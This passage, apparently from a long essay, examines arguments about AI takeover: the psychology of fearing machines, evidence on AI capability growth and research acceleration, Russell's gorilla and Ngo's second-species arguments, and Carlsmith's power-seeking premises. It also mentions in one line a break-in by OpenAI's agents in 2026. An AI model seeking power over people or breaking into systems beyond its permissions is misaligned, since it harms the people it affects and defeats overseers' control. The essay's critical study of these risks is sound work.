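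Geraci's main examples are Hans Moravec, whose forecast that robots would outcompete people had troubled Bill Joy, and the popular writer Ray Kurzweil. Both largely welcomed the future they predicted, so Geraci's reading applies more directly to hopes than to fears. Beth Singler, another contributor to the symposium, connects the two by arguing that both are rooted in anxiety. Syed Mustafa Ali objects that Geraci's account overlooks the history and politics of race and colonialism.

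The resemblance to Revelation may help to explain why talk of AI so often swings between paradise and extinction, but it is little evidence for or against either outcome. People have described nuclear war in the language of Revelation too, and nuclear weapons are real. Singler's point also creates a difficulty for the sceptic. If the same anxiety can make one person hope for machine rule and another dread it, something else must explain why they differ, and it could be an argument.

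### Films and headlines

Yogeeswaran's team suggest that viewers may have learned to fear capable androids from films such as *The Terminator* and *Blade Runner*, in which androids fight people. They did not test this, but their experiment does show that a few minutes of video can change how threatening robots seem, at least straight afterwards.

In *I saw it on YouTube*, Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel examined how 160 people responded to popular online videos of Boston Dynamics robots, along with a more familiar vacuum-cleaning robot. In their view, most of the evidence on how people humanize robots, and on the hopes and fears that robots raise, is anecdotal or comes from a few laboratory studies that don't resemble ordinary life.

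The most direct test of the effect of news is the Zurich experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about it. A headline can frighten readers with a vivid picture, but readers can also learn from it that people who build AI are worried, which is a reason to worry too. The experiments can't show how much of the added worry is unreasonable.

Asking people which films they have seen wouldn't show whether fiction causes the fear, because people who already fear machines may choose different films. A researcher would need to assign the films at random and question the viewers again weeks later. Even a clear result wouldn't show where the screenwriters got the idea. They may have drawn on stories older than cinema, such as the legend of the golem.

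### From explaining the fear to dismissing it

Even if people fear machines because androids unsettle them, because thinking matter disturbs them and because films have taught them to, it does not follow that machines are safe. Someone who believes a mushroom is poisonous because of a dream may still be right. Berent accepts this, writing that her account does not prove a robot rebellion impossible.

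She does say that such scenarios are nowhere in sight, but she bases this on the weakness of AI, not on psychology. She notes that Siri, when asked for restaurants other than McDonald's, listed McDonald's restaurants, and argues that a car that can't reliably avoid an unfamiliar obstacle is unlikely to take the initiative and hijack itself. That evidence is much weaker since the break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026.

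An explanation of this kind can weaken the fear as evidence of danger. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It requires a further premise, that people would have been about as afraid even if the machines posed no danger. Someone might put the chance of a machine takeover at 10% before considering what anybody else thinks. If the public would be equally fearful whether or not the danger was real, learning that the public is fearful should leave the estimate at 10%. If widespread fear is one and a half times as likely when the danger is real, the estimate should rise only to about 14%.

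The research partly supports that premise. Hair and skin do not make a robot more powerful, and film studios choose plots because they are exciting, so fear that comes from a robot's looks or from films is weak evidence about real machines. Fear of a machine that ignores commands, or that does not need people, is stronger evidence. The experiments found both kinds of fear, but they can't show how much of the public's fear is of each kind.

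These studies also measured something very different from the fear that pollsters measure. Corion does not exist, and nobody in the studies had to live or work with the robots in the pictures. The researchers measured how people reacted to a description or a photograph a few minutes after seeing it, and a typical change was less than one point out of seven. Such changes can show what raises or lowers the fear slightly, but not why a person held it before the study began. A lifetime of films or an intuition from childhood could matter far more than a single page about Corion.

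The debunking argument is strongest against people whose only reason for their fear is the feeling itself. It is much weaker against someone who gives reasons, because other people can check those reasons without knowing anything about that person's psychology. This limit applies both to Geraci's reading and to the psychologist Steven Pinker's charge that takeover stories project male rivalry onto machines. Either might explain why an argument for the danger appeals to people, which would be a reason to check the argument more carefully, but it would not show that any step in the argument is false.

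Human psychology can also produce complacency. People like to see their own group as special, which gives them a motive to deny that machines could match them. Ferrari's team cite the observation that once machines could play chess, people no longer thought of it as a typically human skill. Anyone who changes their idea of what is distinctively human after each defeat can keep believing that machines have never done anything that qualifies, however much they learn to do.

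## Why people expect machines to surpass human minds and bodies

Engineers knew that computers had advantages over brains long before AI worked well. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times. This doesn't make a computer think millions of times faster, because a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once, and a program may need a vast number of steps to do what a person does at a glance. Still, AI agents are typically several times faster than skilled people on the software tasks they manage to finish, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

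The ability to copy AI systems may matter even more. A medical school takes years to train a surgeon and must start again with the next, but a company that has trained an AI system can run as many copies as its computers can hold. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's figures. Running copies still costs money, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices.

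Designers can also make a program bigger, whereas a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts. Nothing known to science limits intelligence to the human level. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, asks what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain. Two years earlier, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that every physical quantity is finite, so intelligence probably is too, and people might already be at the maximum. But a finite limit can still be far away, as the speed of light is for a runner, and machines have already passed people at arithmetic and chess.

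Many people expect machines to overtake humans suddenly because of an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the process is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

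Whether the process explodes depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first improvement takes twelve months, and each one lets the machine find the next in half the time. The waits are then 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, which add up to less than two years no matter how many there are. If each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, the two effects cancel and every improvement takes twelve months. If the difficulty grows faster, progress slows. Good's argument doesn't establish which of these is true.

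Kelly gives two reasons to expect the slower kind. First, the futurist Ray Kurzweil told him that each new level of machine ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity than the one before. Second, much of science consists of experiments, which take time however clever the scientist is. For example, nobody can work out how cells age just by thinking about the existing literature.

### How long a task machines can finish

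The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in the time a human expert needs. METR times experts on the tasks, runs the system on each one several times, and fits a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert two hours.

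The system's even chance at tasks of that length is an average, and its success varies from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 the best systems could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

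Even professional forecasters have been too cautious about this measure. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours, a full working week, at the very top of the range she thought likely. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, compared with about five for the previous leader. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) was calling her forecasts much too conservative.

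The longest time horizons are the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer tasks, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

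A more serious limit is that METR's original tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and years of background knowledge, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can do a professional's day of work.

For its November update, METR also tested AI models on tasks that need judgment. It asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible explanation is that much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. That works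 well when a computer can check success at once, as in mathematics, but badly when success is hard to define or takes years to confirm.

### Two tests that machines nearly finished

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzle environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the neutral software that the foundation uses to compare systems, and 99.9% with software that manages the model's memory using a method OpenAI designed. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the organizers don't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because closed puzzles with fixed rules lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing systems, and even that is more than 60 percentage points above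 the best score six months earlier.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, rose almost as steeply. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June Epoch published a corrected set with 43 problems instead of 50, but the corrections can't explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points.

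Anyone who doubted in 2025 that machines could soon do such mathematics was wrong. Still, both tests suit current systems because each has a right answer that a computer can recognize.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence on Good's argument comes from inside the AI companies. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's systems were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that the use of AI in the research itself could account for about 80% of the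 acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR also notes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, so the contribution of AI itself remains uncertain.

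OpenAI reported that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

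OpenAI staff said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came mostly from people. Good's loop requires a machine that can take over the whole job of designing its successor, but these agents do only parts of it. One researcher thought he was still better than the agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the same data to argue against the fast forecasts. He calculates how long a real research task agents can complete 80% of the time. After allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he gets about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap, but not all of it, comes from how task length is measured, since METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert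 who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that the gap is widening.

The agents look much weaker when the standard is 80% success rather than 50%, but some gap remains even at 50%. An agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours has a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, well short of a working week. The agents are improving quickly by either standard, but from a much lower starting point than the famous chart suggests.

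### Fast and slow forecasts

METR's report on Anthropic made several well-known forecasters more alarmed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones points out that these forecasters belong to a small circle, most of whom still expect the extreme dangers to be a few years away. Mowshowitz is more cautious than Kokotajlo. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance that AI research becomes fully automatic in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says that people should also prepare for it to take longer.

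Other experts expect to wait decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would be better than a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with a record of accurate forecasts. They answered in April and May, before METR's visit to Anthropic, and some may have changed their minds since.

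Much of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts comes from disagreement about what will happen after the speed-up that METR found. If AI research stays at double speed, work that would have taken 24 years will take 12. If the speed keeps doubling, the same work could take two or three years. A single measured doubling is consistent with either outcome. Zvi reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

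Forecasts that a breakthrough will happen have a poor record, and so do forecasts that it won't. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Russell thought there were probably decades left to plan for superintelligent machines. He also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. That story is a good reason to distrust confident denials, but it isn't evidence of how often confident predictions of a breakthrough turn out to be wrong.

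### Why bodies have lagged behind minds

People who fear machines often expect them to become physically superior too. Machines surpassed people at individual physical tasks long ago. A crane lifts more than any person, and a car outruns every sprinter, but each does only one job. Kelly wrote that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine could beat an average person at everything that person does physically.

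A robot that replaced a person would need to be fast, dexterous and reliable all at once. Being able to run fast doesn't help a robot find a key by touch among the coins in a pocket.

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that natural selection has improved seeing, balancing and grasping in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people now use these skills without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

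The methods engineers now use to build AI also work better for mental tasks than for physical ones. A language model can learn from the enormous amount of text people have already written, but there is no comparable record of physical skills such as how tightly to grip a wet glass. A program can attempt a coding problem thousands of times in an hour and discard the failures, while a robot has to practise in real time and can break things when it fails. Engineers can let it practise in a simulation instead, but simulated cloth and rubber don't behave quite like the real materials.

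Humanoid robots have begun to work in warehouses and car plants, mostly moving parts or containers of a known shape. Factory work requires high reliability. Suppose a robot picks up one part a minute and succeeds 99% of the time. In an eight-hour shift it makes 480 attempts and fails about five times, and someone has to be there to fix each failure. To fail only once in a five-day week, it would need a success rate of about 99.96%. A factory manager can learn very little about reliability from a video of a robot folding a shirt, because making the video takes only one good attempt.

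None of these obstacles looks permanent, and very capable AI might help engineers overcome them. But for now, the evidence that machines will surpass human bodies is weaker than the evidence about minds and partly depends on the evidence about minds being right.

### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kelly's main objection is that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, because intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator excels at arithmetic. Kelly expects future machines to exceed people in many dimensions, but no single machine to exceed them in all, because every design involves trade-offs.

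Russell replies that a machine could in principle be better than people in every dimension that matters, and would then be smarter even by Kelly's standard. But he doesn't think the argument needs this. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, but Russell notes that this does little to help the chimpanzees.

The reply works against the claim that the comparison is meaningless. One mind can be far better than another at most of what matters for a given purpose, even if the two can't be ranked on some measures. Calling a machine superintelligent requires comparing it with humans on each of a long list of abilities, but it doesn't require a single scale.

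Kelly's point about trade-offs is harder to dismiss, since specialized tools often do beat general ones. But a general machine could surpass people without beating the best specialized machine at anything, and it can use a calculator or a chess program when it needs one.

Kelly was right that machine abilities would be uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that a single scale puts a narrow AI system below people even when it outperforms them at its own task. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR tried to measure the unevenness by applying its method to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several powers of ten.

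Another of Kelly's claims has held up less well. In 2017 he could find no evidence that any measure of machine intelligence was doubling at regular intervals. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, has done so since 2019. It is much narrower than intelligence, but it is the kind of evidence he asked for.

### How much room there is above people

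Even if machines pass people, they might not get far ahead. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding, who thinks the comparison of people with chimpanzees is misleading, uses chess to suggest that people may be closer to the limit of ability than they suppose. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. A beginner has a rating of about 300, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites an estimate that the best possible chess machine would rate around 3600. On these figures, the gap between a beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and the best possible machine.

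To see what a gap of about 700 points means, take the formula for the weaker player's expected score per game:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

Here *d* is the rating gap, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For *d* = 700, 10^(700/400) is about 56.2, so E is about 1/57.2, or 0.0175. In a hundred games, the best human player in history would score less than two points against the perfect machine. He might draw three or four games and lose the rest. The gap is small compared with the range of human skill, but large enough that the machine would win almost every game.

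The ceiling on chess ratings is uncertain. To estimate it, Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, used a computer program to judge how much each move lost compared with the best one, then fitted a line from players' average error to their rating. The line reaches 3571 at zero error. As a check, he considered a player rated 2800 who draws one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. That is an expected score of 0.01, which implies a gap of about 800 points and a ceiling of about 3600.

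ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses a higher rating of roughly 4000. Carlsen could expect about one draw in 300 games against a machine with that rating.

Skill at chess has a limit because the game is finite and nobody can play better than perfectly. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a strong player can sometimes survive against a perfect one. It's much less clear what perfect performance would be in medical research or in persuading a crowd, or how close people are to it. Chess also makes the players take turns. In most of life, a faster mind can act ten times while a slower one is still thinking, and a mind that can be copied can work on a thousand tasks at once. Vinding accepts that chess doesn't reflect all relevant tasks.

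In chess, machines needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 took months, so chess may also be a poor guide to how long machines take to pass through the human range of ability.

### What is established and what is extrapolation

Machines can outperform the best people at particular kinds of thinking, and the list is growing quickly. There is also a strong case that machines could in principle surpass human minds in general. Anyone who rejects it has to believe that evolution happened to stop at the best mind physics allows, or that engineers will never find a better one.

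The prediction that machines will surpass people at nearly everything within a few years is an extrapolation. It assumes that progress on tasks a computer can check will carry over to tasks that need judgment, and that the gains from using AI in AI research will keep compounding. Early evidence on the first assumption is discouraging, and the evidence for the second is mostly not public. But models went from almost nothing to near-perfect scores on two hard tests in little more than a year, so it would be rash to assume that their weakness at judgment will last. A clear sign of improvement would be a model designing a test that METR's staff wanted to use.

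## The gorilla argument: greater intelligence brings rule

Stuart Russell expects trouble if machines become far more intelligent than people, because something similar has already happened to gorillas. About ten million years ago, he writes in *Human Compatible* (2019), the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans. He supposes gorillas would have a very low opinion of the result if they could speak. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes his reason: "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow."

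### Four versions

Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" beside much more intelligent machines, as quoted in a Cato Institute review of his book. Supremacy means having more power than anyone else, while autonomy means running one's own affairs. Luxembourg, for example, has plenty of autonomy without supremacy. People could likewise lose supremacy to machines and still govern themselves, provided the machines left them alone.

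Russell also puts the burden of proof on sceptics. In 2019 he complained that they had not explained why superintelligent machines "will necessarily remain under human control". That is a very high standard, since nobody can show that a nuclear plant will necessarily never melt down. A sceptic should only have to show that losing control is very unlikely. Russell calls the risks neither minimal nor insuperable.

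The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the comparison five years earlier. According to the Oxford Martin School's description of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but people owe their dominant position to their cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and the fate of people would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. This leaves open whether the machine would treat people well. In a 2015 talk, Bostrom added that chimpanzees have never switched humanity off because people foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would be better at this than people are.

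Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named the "second species argument" in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Ngo thinks that people control the world because intelligence lets them organise complex societies and use advanced technology, and that machines will eventually do these things better. His argument also requires the machines to be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals that conflict with what people want, because he doesn't think greater intelligence is enough for them to take over. He claims only that there is a significant chance of a takeover if people make no concerted effort to prevent it.

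Ngo also ranked his four claims by how sure he was of each, assuming the earlier ones held. He was most confident that people would build superintelligent machines, and next most confident that machines with conflicting goals would gain control. He was less sure that the goals would conflict, and least sure that the machines would be agents with large-scale goals. The comparison with gorillas mostly supports the claim about gaining control, and gives less support to the two claims he was less sure of.

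The shortest version of the argument comes from a January 2024 essay by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Its one premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." Because Carlsmith assumes that the machines are more powerful, he doesn't have to show that intelligence brings power. His conclusion recommends an attitude and makes no prediction. He calls the argument an intuition pump, a picture that prompts a judgment without proving it, and regrets that it presents a new kind of mind only as a competitor. People can also meet another kind of mind with curiosity, as they might an octopus, although Carlsmith notes that the octopus is weaker than they are.

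### The argument in steps

Katja Grace and two co-authors broke the argument into steps in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The first step is that humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive abilities. The second, inferred from the first, is that if a "species" with better abilities appears, people will no longer decide what happens in the world, and most of what could have made the future good will be lost. The third is that AI will be that species. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, also from 2024, gives a version in which the abilities include coordination and the conclusion is only that AI will dominate humans.

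The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises in either version. Suppose the tallest girl on a school basketball team scores the most points because of her height. A taller girl might join the school and score none, because she dislikes basketball or the coach leaves her on the bench. Similarly, even if people rule other animals because people are more intelligent, a machine more intelligent than people might have no use for power, or people might prevent it from gaining any.

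A fuller version needs something like these steps:

1. People can decide the fate of other animals mainly because people are more intelligent.
2. The same holds beyond animals. An agent that is far more intelligent than another, and free to act in the same world, can decide the other's fate.
3. Machines will become far more intelligent than people.
4. Those machines will be agents that are free to act in the world.
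5. So machines could decide people's fate.
6. Some of them will have goals that conflict with what people want, and power over people would help them reach those goals.
7. People will fail to stop them.
8. So machines will decide people's fate.
9. What the machines decide will be bad for people.

Step 1 is only evidence for step 2, on which the analogy depends. Step 5 follows from steps 2 to 4. Getting from step 5 to step 8 requires two more premises, one about motives and one about prevention, and gorillas provide little evidence for either. Step 9 needs separate support.

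Steps 5, 8 and 9 conclude that machines could dominate, that they would, and that people would fare badly. An earlier conclusion can be true without the later ones. An emergency surgeon could kill an unconscious patient and decides nearly everything that happens to her for three hours, but usually leaves her better off. People often treat the three conclusions as one, and the wiki version goes straight from losing control of the future to the future losing its value.

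AI Impacts also collected possible motives, and quotes Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, arguing that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant. That is surely right, but it assumes that the machines will want to be dominant, which is what a sceptic doubts.

### Elephants, beetles and empires

The second step, that greater intelligence generally gives an agent power over others, has some counterexamples. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them in any sense. A calculator is better than every human at sums but doesn't dominate anyone.

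The calculator is the easier case for a defender of the argument, who can specify which abilities matter. Ngo names the ones people use to keep control, such as running large organisations and inventing technology, and a calculator can do neither.

To account for the elephants, a defender can say that intelligence brings rule only above some threshold, perhaps the point at which a species can build up technology. That's plausible, but it weakens the evidence. Only one living species is above the threshold, so we have only one case to learn from, and there all the ruled species are below it. People facing smarter machines would be above it. They could study the machines, set traps for them and use other machines against them, none of which gorillas can do to people. So we can't tell from the gorillas how a contest between two sides above the threshold would go.

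Human history includes contests in which both sides had technology. AI Impacts notes that powerful countries today arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent. This is a fair objection to the idea that domination always leads to extinction or lasts for ever, but it is less reassuring about machines. The colonised had the same kind of brain as their colonisers and could learn to use the same weapons, laws and newspapers against them, whereas people might have no way to catch up with a superintelligence.

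In *Domination*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick objects to the gorilla argument. He says that he meets people of superior intelligence all the time in his work and doesn't fear them. He fears anything that might turn people into "domesticated animals grazing in its pasture", by whatever means. He expects that the first machine to dominate people will be "brutally stupid", something like an advertising network that learns to steer what people believe and offers them enough treats to keep them from resisting.

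If Butterick is right, people could lose control before any machine reaches superintelligence, and proof that superintelligence is impossible wouldn't make them safe. His conclusion is similar to that of the gorilla argument, but his reasoning is different. A stupid machine that came to rule people would be a counterexample to the idea that greater intelligence brings rule.

### What happened to the gorillas

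People have harmed gorillas in several ways, and some of them support the argument better than others.

The gorillas' loss of land best supports the gorilla argument. In the late 1960s, Rwanda took about 10,000 hectares out of its Volcanoes National Park, where some of the last mountain gorillas lived, so that farmers could grow pyrethrum, a daisy that yields an insecticide. The planners wanted farmland and had nothing against the gorillas living on it. Stephen Hawking warned that AI could harm people in the same way, by pursuing its goals without any malice toward them.

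Hunting is partly similar, since poachers in the mountains set snares for antelope and sometimes catch gorillas by mistake. But in the lowland forests, hunters also shoot gorillas for their meat. So a weaker species can suffer because it has something the stronger one wants, as well as because it is in the way.

Disease fits the argument less well. In 2002 and 2003, Ebola killed an estimated 5,000 gorillas in and around one sanctuary in the Republic of the Congo. The virus was killing people in the region too. Nobody's intelligence explains those deaths, so they shouldn't count as evidence about what intelligence does. (Respiratory infections that people carry into the forest are a different matter, since gorillas catch them because people can go wherever they like.)

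People with brains as large as today's have lived in Africa for some 300,000 years, but for nearly all of that time they had little power over the fate of gorillas as a species. The known collapses in gorilla populations came in the twentieth century and after, with guns, roads and plantations. A large gap in individual intelligence was therefore not enough to give people that power. They also needed cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and improves, which some critics regard as the real source of human power.

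The number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains, which Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo share, fell from perhaps 450 in 1960 to about 250 in 1981, then recovered to 604 in a census in 2015 and 2016. Another census in 2018 found 459 in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest, the only other place where they live, which brought the total to 1,063. That year the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved them from "critically endangered" to "endangered".

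This counts against the ninth step, at least if that step is supposed to happen automatically. A dominant species can decide to protect a weaker one, make some sacrifices to do so, and succeed.

However, it supports the claim about dependence more strongly than the decline does. Martha Robbins and colleagues compared two sets of Virunga gorillas from 1967 to 2008. Some groups were used to people, and in time rangers guarded them every day and vets treated their injuries. Those groups grew by about 4% a year. The others had only the ordinary protection of a national park and shrank by 0.7% a year. So the gorillas whose lives people managed most closely did best. They survived without supremacy and with rather little autonomy, in two patches of forest surrounded by farms.

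The people who protect gorillas also have reasons that a machine might lack. Many people feel a kinship with gorillas, and Rwanda charges foreign visitors $1,500 each for an hour with a gorilla family.

Mountain gorillas are also a small exception, at roughly 0.3% of all gorillas. Nearly all the rest are western lowland gorillas. Researchers estimated that there were about 360,000 of these in 2013 and that the population was falling by 2.7% a year, which would halve it in about 25 years. If machines treated people as people have treated gorillas, nearly everybody would face slow decline and a few would receive excellent care. It would be unwise to rely on that forecast, but it fits what happened to gorillas better than either extermination or kindly rule does.

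### What a comparison can prove

Three years before his one-premise version, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, called the species comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". He noted that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Human control over other species also has limits, and whether intelligence best explains it is open to dispute. He gave most weight to the fact that people will control much of how they build machines, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

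A more general objection is that people should stop arguing about AI by analogy, because it is too easy to pick a comparison for the feeling it produces. Someone who wants AI to sound dangerous can mention gorillas, while someone who wants it to sound safe can mention sheepdogs, which run faster and hear better than the shepherd but obey him because people bred them to. Each comparison matches a few facts about AI, but neither shows how likely a takeover is. A vivid comparison can still make listeners feel that they have learned how future machines will behave.

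On this view, it is better to start from what companies do. They train AI systems on human writing, test them, discard versions that behave badly, and sell the rest to customers who want something they can trust. A rival species that evolved on its own would not have gone through this process.

Ngo doubts that people can do without such comparisons. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, he concedes that his claims about machines' goals may rely too heavily on human examples. But he argues that the main reason to expect AGI to matter so much is that human history shows the importance of intelligence. He also argues that nobody has a clear way to reason about generally intelligent systems without drawing on humans, the only example available. Ngo adds that people succeeded through a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence. This point supports his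 critics as much as him, because a machine might have the intelligence without the drive.

The alternative also depends on a comparison, though a less obvious one. People who expect future machines to be trustworthy because today's products mostly are treat a superintelligence as a better version of a current product. That comparison may be closer than the one with gorillas and humans, but people have to argue for it too.

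Comparisons are most useful for refuting general claims, because one real case can be enough. The pyrethrum farms are a counterexample to the idea that a weaker party is safe as long as the stronger one bears it no ill will. Carlsmith also uses chimpanzees as a counterexample, against the assumption that a takeover requires a single machine to rule the world. He points out that no single person or institution rules the world today, yet chimpanzees are still powerless beside humans. This doesn't make a takeover by many machines likely, but it removes one reason for calling it impossible.

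Russell uses another comparison, which Ngo repeats, to judge how much attention the danger deserves. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century, people might doubt that the message was real, or that the aliens were hostile, and still think it worth a great deal of effort to prepare. This is a reasonable argument for studying the problem, but it doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, and Ngo warns against applying it when that probability is much less than 1%.

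### Six premises instead of a comparison

Carlsmith replaced the comparison with a chain of six premises and gave each a probability. He published it in April 2021, when he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. (In a farewell post in November 2025, Carlsmith announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, to help design the character of its Claude models.)

His chain is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. They don't have to be superintelligent, because they need to excel at only some of those tasks. The probability of each premise assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the last column multiplies the probabilities together.

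| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
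| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

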